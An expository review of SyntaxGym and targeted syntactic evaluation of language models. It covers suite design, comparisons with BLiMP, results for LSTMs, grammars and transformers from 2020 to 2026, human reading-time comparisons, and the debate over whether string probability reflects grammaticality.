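The agreement and licensing suites adapt the constructions of Marvin and Linzen. The four-condition designs come from experiments that measure how long people spend reading a critical word. In *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019), Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues applied these designs to language models, using surprisal instead of reading time. They wrote 23 items with opening clauses like "As the doctor studied the textbook", 32 with missing commas, and 29 like "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet".

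Futrell and colleagues used regression to estimate the average size of an effect over all items, whereas SyntaxGym counts how many items show a difference in the right direction, regardless of its size. In the sentences about the woman, leaving out "who was" raised the surprisal of "tripped" by 3.6 bits in Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM. The increase was only 0.3 bits in a small LSTM trained on about a million words, but it was still statistically significant. A few extreme items can make an average large, while a high SyntaxGym score requires a consistent pattern across items. However, SyntaxGym gives a difference of 0.01 bits the same weight as one of 10 bits.

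Ignoring the size of an effect can also hide differences between models and people. When a misleading stretch of a sentence gets longer, people usually have more trouble recovering from it. Futrell and colleagues found that in Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM, the effect at the critical word instead became smaller. The model could still satisfy the same inequality at both lengths.

The filler–gap suites follow Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*. Their design combines the presence or absence of a filler with the presence or absence of a gap:

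| | No gap | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| "that" | *I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise* | \**I know that the lion devoured at sunrise* |
| "what" | \**I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise* | *I know what the lion devoured at sunrise* |

Wilcox and colleagues combined the four surprisals into one number, the licensing interaction:

$$(S_{\text{what, no gap}} - S_{\text{that, no gap}}) - (S_{\text{what, gap}} - S_{\text{that, gap}})$$

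A positive value should mean the model connects the filler with the gap. Suppose "what" correctly makes a gap 6 bits less surprising, but also makes "a gazelle" 1 bit less surprising when it should make that phrase more surprising. The interaction is then −1 − (−6) = 5, which is positive despite the error. SyntaxGym splits the formula into two comparisons, one for the filled position and one for the gap, and the model would fail this item because it gets the first one wrong.

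### Comparison with BLiMP

Gauthier and colleagues name three differences between SyntaxGym and BLiMP: how much of the sentence is scored, how many comparisons a model must get right, and who writes the sentences.

The effect of scoring only a critical region is visible in real numbers. The Hugging Face page for SyntaxGym gives GPT-2's surprisals for one item from a suite on gross syntactic expectation. In this table, "first clause" covers everything before the point where the sentence either ends or continues with a second clause:

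| Opening | First clause | Ending there | Second clause instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a word such as "after" | 131.4 | 7.5 | 26.5 |
| Without it | 128.1 | 1.8 | 38.1 |

GPT-2 passes the item because the opening word makes an ending more surprising and a second clause less surprising. Comparing whole sentences would give the same answers here, but the surprisals of the first clauses differ by 3.3 for reasons unrelated to whether a main clause follows. If the opening word had reduced the surprisal of the second clause by only 2, the whole-sentence comparison would have given the wrong answer, as happened with some of Marvin and Linzen's polarity items. The problem matters much less for pairs that differ only in one word near the end.

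A critical region also has a disadvantage, because the suite's author has to predict where an error should raise a model's surprisal. Wilcox and colleagues point out that *I know what the lion devoured a gazelle* is not yet ungrammatical at "a gazelle", since the sentence could still end in "with". A model that gives this ending some probability need not assign high surprisal to "a gazelle". They therefore measured surprisal over the rest of the clause as well as at a single point. In sentences of this kind, the SyntaxGym suite scores only the noun phrase, so it tests whether a model predicts an early gap more than whether it detects an ungrammatical sentence.

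SyntaxGym scores look low beside BLiMP scores because a model must get several comparisons right to pass an item. If a model won 90% of single comparisons and its errors were independent, it would pass 81% of items with two comparisons and 73% of items with three. Guessing gives 50% on BLiMP and around 25% on most SyntaxGym suites, so scores on the two tests are not directly comparable.

SyntaxGym's format can also express BLiMP's rule, because an asterisk in place of a region number stands for the whole sentence. BLiMP's format cannot express garden-path tests, because it needs an ungrammatical sentence and they have none. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) sorts SyntaxGym's conditions into "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and its lists contain none of the garden-path conditions. It also counts sentences like *The minister praised the building, it started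 to rain* as unacceptable, although Hu and colleagues mark this one only as doubtful.

People wrote the SyntaxGym items by hand, so the test is much smaller than BLiMP, whose items a program generated from templates. Gauthier and colleagues argue that some constructions are too delicate to generate from templates. A garden-path sentence, for example, works only if the wrong reading is plausible at first. "Kicked" misleads because children do kick things, and a program that picked a verb at random would often spoil the effect.

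### Size, coverage and access

Suites typically have 20 to 30 items, and a few have about 40. In a suite of 28, each item is worth 3.6 percentage points. If the 28 were a random sample of such sentences, GPT-2's score of 78.6% would be compatible with a true pass rate of about 60% to 90%. Two models that differ by one or two items on a suite are therefore practically tied. Averages over all the suites are more reliable. A BLiMP paradigm has a far smaller margin of error because it has 1,000 pairs, although the pairs are very similar.

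Hu and colleagues checked the suites' coverage against a standard textbook, Andrew Carnie's *Syntax*. Of the 47 phenomena in its chapter summaries, the suites involve 16, spread over 11 of 15 chapters. This count is generous, since it includes "parts of speech", which no suite tests directly, because a model must tell nouns from verbs to pass the pseudo-cleft suites. Case, ellipsis, control and raising are missing, though BLiMP covers the last three. The suites are also only in English, so they cannot test how a model handles features such as the rich verb endings of Turkish.

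SyntaxGym launched without human scores. Gauthier and colleagues planned to add them later, but the 2020 suites have no equivalent of BLiMP's figure for individual people. People would not necessarily score 100%. Even when a garden-path effect is clear on average, one person's reading times vary a great deal from item to item, so requiring three inequalities to hold on every item would probably be too strict for people as well.

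To run a suite, a researcher needs the model's probabilities for specific words, including improbable ones. Hu and colleagues tested only models that read from left to right, because many suites depend on what a reader expects before seeing the rest of the sentence. BERT, which uses the words on both sides of the one it predicts, would need different tests.

Syntactic language models, which predict sentence structure together with the words or have a built-in bias towards structure, often need an extra calculation. A recurrent neural network grammar, for instance, gives a probability to each combination of words and structure. To find the probability of the words alone, a program has to add up the probabilities of all the structures they could have. There are too many to list, so Futrell and colleagues kept only the most probable ones at each word. The surprisal of the next word is then

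$$S(w_t) = -\log_2 \frac{P(w_1 \dots w_t)}{P(w_1 \dots w_{t-1})}$$

where both probabilities are sums over the structures that the program kept. *GiLT* (2026), which adds graphs of the relations between words to a transformer, uses a similar search to run the SyntaxGym suites.

Access is a bigger obstacle with commercial models, many of which return only text, or probabilities for just a few of the most likely tokens. If "know" is not among those tokens after *The farmer near the clerks*, a researcher can tell that it is less probable than the listed tokens, but cannot calculate its surprisal. The problem is worse for garden paths, because the third inequality requires four exact surprisals for a word that should have a low probability in a good model.

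## Results from the SyntaxGym suites, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, a model's design affected its SyntaxGym score more than the amount of training text did, and models with built-in sentence structure clearly outscored plain LSTMs. By 2026, a plain transformer with a billion parameters scored 88%, and training on parse trees raised this by only two points. Models' surprisals usually differ in the right direction but greatly underestimate how much difficult sentences slow readers down, so a high score does not mean that a model responds to sentences as people do.

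### The 2020 experiment

Hu and colleagues trained five types of model on four samples of text from the *Wall Street Journal* of 1987 to 1989. The samples had 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens, and each contained all the smaller ones. The researchers count 34 test suites, although the constructions they list add up to 33.

The table gives each model's perplexity on the same held-out text:

| Model | Built-in sentence structure | Perplexity after 1 million tokens | Perplexity after 42 million tokens |
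|---|---|---|---|
| Five-word model | None | 240.2 | 106.1 |
| LSTM | None | 98.2 | 57.1 |
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | A bias towards nested phrases | 71.8 | 56.4 |
| Recurrent neural network grammar | Predicts phrase structure with the words | 122.5 | 69.6 |
| Transformer with GPT-2's design | None | 529.9 | 32.1 |

They also tested five pretrained models: the LSTMs of Gulordava and colleagues and of Google, Transformer-XL, and two sizes of OpenAI's own GPT-2. The larger GPT-2, GPT-2-XL, had the highest SG score, more than twice that of the plain LSTM. Every type of neural model did better than guessing, which passes about 25% of items. The five-word model never did much better than guessing.

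### Perplexity and SG scores

Models with lower perplexity did not reliably have higher SG scores. The recurrent neural network grammars had worse perplexity than the LSTMs at every corpus size but clearly better SG scores. Comparisons between corpus sizes are less reliable, because models trained on more text had larger vocabularies and so had to predict rarer words.

Very large differences in perplexity did correspond to differences in SG scores. Among the neural models, the transformers had the worst perplexity and SG scores on the two smaller samples and the best on the two larger ones. This fits Gulordava and colleagues' results for agreement.

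A more recent example comes from *GiLT*, the 2026 paper that adds graphs of the relations between words to a transformer. The paper compares six trained versions of the model that differ only in which features of the graph they use. All six had a perplexity of 14.9, but their SG scores ranged from 73.8% to 79.7%, so perplexity could not have identified the version with the highest SG score.

### Design and amount of text

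Hu and colleagues compared the effects of design and data by fitting a statistical model that predicted the score on each suite from the type of language model and the number of training tokens. Both improved the predictions, which were somewhat worse without the type than without the number of tokens. One recurrent neural network grammar matched a model without built-in structure trained on about 100 times as much text. The transformers trained on 14 and 42 million tokens scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on more than 100 times as much text.

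The transformer result is weaker evidence than it looks, because those models split text into word pieces that OpenAI had derived from its own, much larger collection of web pages. They therefore started with some information from that collection, while the other models read whole words. When the researchers trained transformers on whole words from the two larger samples, perplexity was still good but SG scores fell sharply. They describe this test as preliminary, but it suggests that much of GPT-2's success came from how it split words.

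The grammars had no such advantage in vocabulary, but for every training sentence they also received a parse tree, which shows how the words group into phrases. The comparison therefore shows that structure helps when it is supplied, but it is weaker evidence of how well different designs learn from text alone.

The conclusion also applies only to a narrow range of data. The largest sample, 42 million tokens, was tiny compared with what current models learn from. Within that range, more text made little difference to most circuits. The main exception was agreement, on which the models trained on a million tokens did badly.

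In 2019, van Schijndel and colleagues asked how much more text an LSTM would need. They trained 125 LSTMs, combining five layer sizes with five amounts of Wikipedia text, from 2 to 80 million words, and five samples of each amount. They tested the models on Marvin and Linzen's constructions with common verbs such as *is* and *has*. Accuracy stopped improving beyond 400 units per layer. Increasing the text from 20 to 40 million words raised accuracy overall, but increasing it from 40 to 80 million did not.

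Oddly, the LSTMs had trouble with *The authors laugh and have / \*has books*, in which no other noun comes between the subject and either verb. Larger LSTMs trained on more text did better on a longer version, *The authors know many different languages and have / \*has books*. The usual explanation for agreement errors, that the network loses track of a distant subject, cannot account for the trouble with the short sentence. The LSTMs seem to have learned the pattern from long examples without extending it to short ones.

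To estimate how much text would be enough, the researchers assumed that every doubling removes the same share of the remaining errors. If a model has error rate $e_0$ after $N_0$ tokens, and a fraction $r$ of its errors remains after each doubling, its error rate after $N$ tokens is

$$e(N) = e_0\, r^{\log_2(N/N_0)}$$

They estimated $r$ from the step between 20 and 40 million words. By this estimate, the LSTMs would need more than 10 billion tokens to match people on each construction where they still trailed, and trillions to reach 99.99% accuracy on most of them.

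Such estimates depend heavily on $r$. Suppose an LSTM makes errors in 30% of sentences after 80 million tokens and people make them in 15%. The LSTM needs about 8 billion tokens to match people if 90% of the errors remain after each doubling of the training text, but more than 900 billion if 95% remain. The paper's own figures for the long sentence about the authors vary even more, from 10 billion tokens to 20 quadrillion or about 4 × 10⁷⁸, depending on which doubling is used to calculate $r$. The published estimate uses the smallest of these. The figures support the claim that LSTMs improve slowly with more text, but they vary too much to predict how much text an LSTM would need.

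### Licensing and added words

Licensing, which covers negative polarity items and reflexive pronouns, was the weak point in 2020. Most of the models Hu and colleagues trained did badly on it, as did the two large LSTMs. A model's design made little difference. Only OpenAI's two GPT-2 models did clearly better.

The researchers suggest that these constructions are harder to learn because the second word is optional. A subject needs a verb, so nearly every sentence gives a model some practice in agreement, but a sentence that begins with "No managers" can easily end without "any" or "ever".

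In *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans*, Wilcox, Vani and Levy (2021) looked at the individual comparisons and found two more specific problems. The first concerns the position of "no". "Ever" should be less surprising after *No senator that the lawyer liked has* than after *The senator that no lawyer liked has*. The models did much worse than people on this comparison, as one would expect if they responded to "no" almost wherever it appeared.

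The second problem looks like a bias against the feminine pronoun and is probably not syntactic. The models often gave "herself" a lower probability than "themselves" even after a singular subject such as "the queen", but this did not happen with "himself". Since there is no partial credit, the bias alone can make a model fail an item. Some of the low licensing scores therefore reflect how probable a model rates each pronoun in general.

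The five suites that have a second version with extra words separated the models more clearly. Among the models trained for the experiment, the recurrent neural network grammars had more stable scores than the ordered-neurons LSTM. Although GPT-2-XL has no built-in phrase structure, its score on the original suites was nearly perfect, and the extra words did not lower it.

### Whether built-in structure still helps

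The success of the grammars in 2020 encouraged researchers to build similar structure into transformers. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) found that most such models had higher SG scores than a plain GPT-2. Most of those that combined the words of each finished phrase into a single representation did better still. But *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) points out that many models with a bias towards structure had been trained on only 1 to 30 million words, so it was unclear whether the benefit would last with more text.

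*GiLT* shows a benefit that is hard to interpret. The researchers used the same 42-million-token newspaper sample as Hu and colleagues. A plain transformer scored 72.1%, and adding parameters did not help, as a larger one scored 71.8%. The best type of graph, which records relations of meaning between words, such as who does what, raised the score to 79.7%. Graphs of purely syntactic relations raised it to only 72.3%.

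The researchers then started from OpenAI's medium-sized GPT-2, which scored 79.4%. Further training on the newspaper text raised this to 84.6% without graphs and 85.5% with them, so most of the improvement came from the text. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that access to parse trees improved the BLiMP accuracy of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but that further training without the trees did too.

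In the largest test so far, published in October 2026 as *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues trained transformers with up to a billion parameters. Their simplest method writes the parse tree into the text as labelled brackets, so that *Cats chase mice* becomes "(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)". The model uses standard attention and learns to predict the brackets along with the words.

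The brackets make the text about 2.4 times as long in tokens, which gives the model more steps of computation for each sentence. To check whether this alone would help, the researchers trained other models on plain text with a meaningless "pause" token after every ordinary token. The table shows the SG scores:

| Training text | 100 million parameters | 500 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
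|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 69.8% | 80.9% | 88.0% |
| With parse trees | 81.4% | 83.4% | 90.0% |
| With pause tokens | 75.1% | 79.0% | 86.5% |

The advantage of parse trees over plain text falls from 11.6 points to 2.6 and then to 1.9. It is tempting to conclude that larger models work out sentence structure for themselves and no longer need the trees. That may be true, but this experiment cannot establish it, because the three sizes also learned from different text:

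- The smallest models read about 10 billion tokens of BBC News, in which some articles appeared as many as 64 times.
- The middle group read 0.8 billion tokens of BBC News with the duplicates removed.
- The largest models read about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages.

In an earlier run, Wang and colleagues trained models with 500 million parameters on the repetitive version of the news text. The plain model scored 71.1% on SyntaxGym and the model with parse trees only 63.1%, even though the trees improved perplexity from 17.3 to 16.0 and BLiMP accuracy from 64.7% to 76.1%. The choice of text may explain why the results differed from those of the later run, but the training settings also differed. A single pair of SyntaxGym scores therefore seems a weak basis for deciding whether parse trees help.

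Some of the benefit at the smallest size also did not come from correct structure. Pause tokens provided almost half of the gain from correct brackets, and brackets shuffled into the wrong places provided more than half, raising the score to 76.6%, although the researchers scored that model without brackets. At the two larger sizes, pause tokens lowered the score, so extra computation does not explain the small advantage that trees still have there.

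Wang and colleagues also compared ordinary attention with special versions that force the model to combine the words of each phrase. On the SyntaxGym suites, ordinary attention over bracketed text did better than either of the two main special versions at both sizes they tested. This is surprising because Kuncoro and colleagues found in 2018 that bracketed text did not help an LSTM. A transformer can attend directly to any earlier bracket, which may be why it makes better use of bracketed text.

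### What the average contains

The averages for 2026 are not comparable with those of 2020, which gave each suite equal weight. *GiLT* calculates a score for each of the six circuits and then averages the six, and the scores of Wang and colleagues follow the same rule. Licensing has ten suites and centre embedding has two, so the newer rule gives less weight to licensing, on which models do badly, and more to centre embedding, on which they do well. Weighting the circuits by their number of suites would lower the plain billion-parameter model's score from 88% to roughly 84%, and that of the model with parse trees from 90% to roughly 86%.

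The scores for the separate circuits show where the gains came from:

| Circuit | 500 million, plain | 500 million, trees | 1 billion, plain | 1 billion, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 64.9% | 75.4% | 87.7% | 86.0% |
| Centre embedding | 91.1% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 100.0% |
| Garden-path effects | 78.3% | 80.3% | 93.4% | 98.0% |
| Gross syntactic expectation | 94.6% | 91.3% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
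| Licensing | 79.0% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 78.2% |
| Long-distance dependencies | 77.5% | 80.3% | 78.4% | 77.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement between the two plain models was in agreement and garden paths. Van Schijndel and colleagues had concluded from early results with GPT and BERT that transformers shared the LSTMs' difficulty with agreement, and that training on more text was unlikely to solve it. That conclusion now looks too pessimistic for transformers. Their concern about learning from the amount of language a child hears is a separate matter, because no child hears 100 billion words.

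Small differences in this table mean very little. The agreement scores of the two models with a billion parameters are consistent with 50 and 49 correct items out of 57, so the plain model leads by a single item. Centre embedding accounts for almost half of the trees' overall advantage at this size, because its two small suites make up a sixth of the average.

Models now score lowest on the licensing and long-distance dependency circuits, where the larger plain model did little or no better than the smaller one. For long-distance dependencies, the test may be partly at fault. In one suite, a model passes only if "the businessman" is more surprising in *You remember who the businessman showed …* than in the same sentence with "that" instead of "who". Kumon and Yanaka object that nothing is ungrammatical yet at that point, as in the example of the lion and the gazelle.

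They also strengthened the output of three attention heads that Pythia-1b uses for filler–gap dependencies. Scores rose on many of the suites but not on this one, which fits their objection. The suite may still measure something real about people, since English readers tend to expect the gap early. Wilcox and colleagues found that this expectation was weaker in models.

### Larger models

A billion parameters is small by current standards. Few researchers report SyntaxGym scores for models of any size. Of the 337 articles in Graichen and colleagues' 2026 review of syntax in transformers, only three used SyntaxGym. Commercial models are also hard to test, because their developers seldom provide the probabilities that the suites require.

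*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* used the suites' sentences to test six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, but it treated each sentence separately. It measured how often an acceptable sentence had a higher average log probability per token than an unacceptable one, even if the two were otherwise unrelated. This is much harder than a comparison within an item, and the results cannot be converted into SG scores.

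Testing larger models on garden paths, centre embedding and gross syntactic expectation would probably reveal little, because the plain billion-parameter model already passes over 93% of the items in these three circuits. New, harder items would be more useful.

### Comparing models with human readers

The 2020 suites had no human scores. Wilcox and colleagues provided the closest equivalent in 2021 by measuring how people read the sentences in 16 suites adapted from those of Hu and colleagues. They compared the results with those of Google's LSTM, Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM, GPT-2 and recurrent neural network grammars.

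Participants read each sentence word by word, choosing at each step which of two words continued it. The time they took shows how hard the word was to process. The wrong option was normally a real word that did not fit, but at an ungrammatical word neither option would have fitted. At those points, and at some others chosen at random, the wrong option was a made-up word, so the right choice was clear.

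Thirty people read each item. The researchers scored the readers in the same way as models, by checking whether the critical words took longer to read on average in the ungrammatical version. They used only simple comparisons between two conditions, so guessing gives 50%.

People and models scored about equally well. People did better than chance on most of the 16 suites; the main exceptions were three of the four suites on reflexive pronouns. The suites on which people were less consistent also tended to be harder for the models, with correlations from 0.45 for Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM to 0.71 for GPT-2. A model that scores below 100% therefore does not necessarily differ from people, at least when reading time is the measure. People do better when they can compare two whole sentences and choose the better one.

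### The right direction but the wrong size

These scores ignore the size of an effect. To compare sizes, Wilcox and colleagues converted surprisal into time. They first estimated how many milliseconds each extra bit of surprisal adds to people's reactions, allowing for the length and frequency of the word. If this rate is $\beta$, the predicted slowdown is

$$\Delta t = \beta\,(S_{\text{ungrammatical}} - S_{\text{grammatical}})$$

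For GPT-2, $\beta$ was 12 milliseconds per bit. Suppose GPT-2 gives an incorrect verb 5 bits more surprisal than the correct one, which makes the incorrect verb 32 times less probable. The predicted slowdown is then 60 milliseconds. If people slow down by 160 milliseconds, GPT-2 passes the comparison but predicts less than half of the slowdown.

The models' actual predictions were too small by an average of 95 milliseconds for GPT-2 and 107 to 126 milliseconds for the other three models. GPT-2's predicted slowdowns would have had to be about four times as large to fall within the human range on 90% of the tests. Those of Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM would have had to be 23 times as large.

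Wilcox and colleagues concluded that models are less sensitive than people to violations of grammar. Alternatively, surprisal may capture only part of what slows people down. A reader who misreads a sentence has to notice the mistake and find another reading, which takes time that has little to do with how predictable the word was.

Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* by recording the eye movements of 368 readers. They used their own sentences, including garden paths such as *The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation*, where "deserves" reveals that "sent" was not the main verb. They compared the recordings with 409 sets of surprisals from LSTMs, transformers and other language models.

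The table gives the extra difficulty at the word that resolves the ambiguity, averaged over three types of garden path:

| Measure | People | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word before moving forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Backward eye movements | 92% more | 8% more |
| Total time before getting past the word, if the reader looks back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicted the extra reading time fairly well when readers carried on, but accounted for almost none of it when they went back to reread. After words with 12 to 15 bits of surprisal, readers who looked back took about 800 milliseconds to get past the next word in ordinary sentences and about 1,840 in garden-path sentences. A different formula for converting surprisal into time would not solve the problem, because it would still predict equal times for equal surprisals.

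The shortfall on garden-path sentences is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in a model's grammar. A model can predict the next word much as people do without its predictions reflecting the time people take to repair a misreading. It is less clear whether this also explains the shortfall on the outright grammatical errors in most of Wilcox and colleagues' suites. Their participants could not look back, so any time spent on repair would have been included in the reading time for the word itself. But the models may also have given ungrammatical words too much probability.

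Timkey and colleagues found that models with more parameters and more training text, though better at prediction, predicted garden-path effects that were smaller and further from the human ones. This change would not affect a model's SyntaxGym score as long as the inequalities still held. Recurrent neural network grammars predicted effects of about the same size as the other models did, whether they tracked one possible structure for the sentence or a thousand.

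## Whether a higher probability shows knowledge of grammar

The scores in the previous sections all depend on the inference that a model has learned something about grammar if it gives the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Some linguists reject this inference because probability and grammaticality are different things, and the probability of a single sentence does reveal little about its grammar. Comparing two sentences can still be informative, provided both convey the same message and a much simpler model cannot pass the same test. Experiments that change a model's internal activity add a separate kind of evidence.

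### The threshold objection

People can recognise that *The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died* is correct but unlikely, and that *The keys to the cabinet is on the table* is likely but wrong. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) use these examples to argue that correctness and likelihood are separate in the human mind. A language model directly provides only likelihood, and they consider it unclear whether models represent correctness at all. Roni Katzir, a co-author, wrote in 2023 that the distinction is "entirely foreign" to language models. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* quotes this phrase and disputes it.

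It is easy to find ungrammatical strings that have a higher probability under a language model than grammatical ones. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, give the example of *Snails died the old*, which has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ under GPT-2. This is about 64 times the probability of the grammatical *The ancient crustaceans expired* (about 2⁻⁵⁵), because the words in the grammatical sentence are rarer.

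The critics argue that if probability measured grammaticality, grammatical sentences should score above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it, since people can judge a sentence without seeing a faulty version next to it. In 2024, critics looked for the best threshold in the sentence probabilities of 13 models, but even that classified only 55% to 61% of the sentences correctly, when guessing would give about 50%.

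Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, asked whether ungrammatical sentences at least surprise models in a way that other odd sentences do not. They wrote 50 sets of sentences like this one and ran them through eight models:

| *John was craving a glass of …* | Type |
|---|---|
| *cold water* | Grammatical and common |
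| *cold beer* | Grammatical, less common |
| \**water cold* | Ungrammatical |
| *cold tears* | Grammatical, but an odd thing to want |
| *cold laptops* | Grammatical, but makes no sense |

The researchers measured how much each change raised the sentence's surprisal compared with the "cold water" version. In every model, the ungrammatical endings raised it more than the less common ones. But endings like "cold laptops" raised it even more. Endings like "water cold" and endings like "cold tears" did not differ reliably in seven of the models, and in the eighth the "cold tears" endings were more surprising.

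We therefore can't tell from a high surprisal alone what caused it. Leivada and colleagues go further and argue that minimal pairs seem to measure grammar only because researchers have removed every other source of surprise. This argument is less convincing, because removing other causes is the purpose of a controlled experiment.

### Messages and errors

In 2025, Hu and colleagues published a formal reply, *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and Levy had also worked on the SyntaxGym suites. Their co-authors here, Song and Mahowald, had not.) They start with how text comes about. A writer has a message $m$ and expresses it either correctly ($g = 1$) or with an error ($g = 0$). The same string $s$ could come from several messages, so its probability is a sum over all of them:

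$$P(s) = \sum_{m}\,\sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

Here $P(m)$ is the probability that somebody wants to convey the message $m$, and $P(g \mid m)$ is the probability that they express it correctly or incorrectly. $P(s \mid m, g)$ is the probability that the result is the string $s$.

For a grammatical sentence, nearly all of this sum comes from the one message that the sentence correctly expresses. Errors are rare, so

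$$P(s) \approx P(m)$$

Now take an ungrammatical string $s'$ that differs from $s$ by one error. To produce it, a writer must intend $m$, make an error, which has a small probability $\varepsilon$, and make this particular error out of $K$ possible ones. If no other message is close enough to matter,

$$P(s') \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\,P(m) \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{P(s)}{P(s')} \approx \frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

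The probability of the message cancels out, leaving only the probability of the error. If $\varepsilon$ is 1/100 and $K$ is 10 (both invented values), the grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, however strange the message is.

The moon example shows what happens when the messages differ. Combining *the* or *a* with *moon* or *moons* and *emerge* or *emerges* gives eight strings, of which three are grammatical: *The moon emerges*, *A moon emerges* and *The moons emerge*. Suppose that people write about one particular moon 5,000 times as often as about several. With the same values of $\varepsilon$ and $K$, the relative probabilities are roughly these:

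| String | Likeliest message | Relative probability |
|---|---|---|
| *The moon emerges* | One moon | 5,000 |
| \**The moon emerge* | One moon, with an error | 5 |
| *The moons emerge* | Several moons | 1 |

Comparing the first two strings gives the right answer by a wide margin. Comparing the last two gives the wrong answer, as it did with GPT-2, even though all the numbers come from the same writer with the same grammar.

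Counting edits is not enough to avoid this problem. Hu and colleagues count seven minimal pairs among the eight strings, where each pair has a grammatical and an ungrammatical string one edit apart. One of these pairs is *The moons emerge* and \**The moon emerge*. But it fails their formal definition, which also requires the intended message to be by far the most likely one behind the ungrammatical string. BLiMP's pairs with "only", on which Llama 3 did badly, may have a similar problem, because moving "only" changes what the sentence means.

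The reply also explains why no threshold on raw probability can separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. Probabilities add up to one, so if an ungrammatical string has a probability of one in a billion, at most a billion strings can be at least that probable. English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, since there is no limit on their length, so all but at most a billion of them must be less probable than the ungrammatical string. The same problem arises for any model that gives some ungrammatical string a probability above zero, however well it has learned the grammar.

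### Tests on 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, including BLiMP and part of SyntaxGym. They used a small and a large model for each language, which for English were GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and Llama 3 with 70 billion.

If both sentences in a pair depend on the same message, their probabilities should be correlated across pairs. They were, and the correlation was generally weaker when the two sentences were less similar in meaning, as estimated by a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. But almost any theory would predict a correlation, because two sentences that share nearly all their words will have similar probabilities.

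The next prediction was that the more strongly a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, the more acceptable people should find that sentence compared with the other. The pairs came from articles in a linguistics journal and from a textbook on Chinese syntax, and people had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. In both languages, the differences in probability were correlated with the differences in rating. This is stronger evidence because it links the model's preference within a pair to judgements of single sentences, which the critics consider a fair test.

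This correlation, too, should be weaker for pairs that are less similar in meaning. It was weaker for such pairs in English, but there was no clear sign of this in Chinese. The Chinese set had only 213 pairs, with a narrower range of similarity, and the model that measured similarity may also have been worse for Chinese.

The last prediction was that probability might separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not compared in pairs. The researchers measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly picked grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly picked ungrammatical one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

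The researchers tried raw log probability and four scores that adjust it for sentence length, word frequency or both. No AUC was above 0.75, so even the best score got at least one in four random comparisons wrong. When they compared only sentences from the same pair, the same models were right about 80% of the time. Average log probability per token was among the best scores, so adjusting for length helped somewhat.

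The low AUC fits the theory but only weakly supports it, because a prediction that separation might be poor is hard to refute. The theory does answer the threshold objection, since a model can have learned a rule and still fail this test. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, still consider whether minimal pairs show real syntactic ability an open question. Ziv and colleagues use such comparisons in their experiments, but call the standard "extremely lenient" because even a tiny preference for the right sentence counts as success.

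### What the argument assumes

In the derivation, each message has exactly one correct wording, so *Sam gave presents to the children* and *Sam gave the children presents* count as two messages. This assumption mostly just determines how messages are counted, but other assumptions can fail in ways that affect a test.

One assumption is that errors are rare and about equally likely whatever the message. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence with three levels of centre embedding may be more prone to errors. Agreement after an attractor is another likely exception, because people often get it wrong. If a quarter of writers made the same agreement error, the correct verb would be only three times as probable as the wrong one, and a small disturbance could reverse their order.

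The argument also assumes that no message one error away is much more probable, and this assumption fails for *The moons emerge*. Researchers can reduce this risk by changing the verb instead of the noun, because the subject then makes the intended number clear.

Finally, the theory describes the text that people write, so it applies to a model only if the model has learned a fairly accurate distribution of that text. The theory explains why a model that has learned the grammar should give the correct sentence a higher probability. But a model could also do this by learning which words often occur together, so researchers still have to check each test for shortcuts.

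### The choice of verbs

*Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* criticises tests that use only a few hand-chosen verbs. Such tests cannot show whether a model handles agreement whatever the verb, or how often it would write a correct verb by itself. Suppose a model correctly prefers *are* to *is* after *The keys to the cabinet*, but wrongly prefers *exists* to *exist*. It scores 100% on a test that uses only *be*, but 50% on one that counts both verbs equally. If *are* and *exist* together get 70% of the probability of the four forms, the model will pick a correct form 70% of the time when it samples one of the four.

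The paper introduced a separate score for each question. One is the share of verbs for which the model prefers the correct form. The other weights the verbs by how likely the model is to produce them:

$$\frac{\sum_v P(v_{\text{correct}})}{\sum_v \left[P(v_{\text{correct}}) + P(v_{\text{incorrect}})\right]}$$

The researchers applied both scores to existing test sentences. For GPT-2-XL they used 1,265 verbs, with these results in percent:

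| Sentences | Original verbs | All verbs equally | Weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 100 | 86 | 90 |
| Inside a reported clause | 89 | 65 | 96 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 96 | 76 | 84 |
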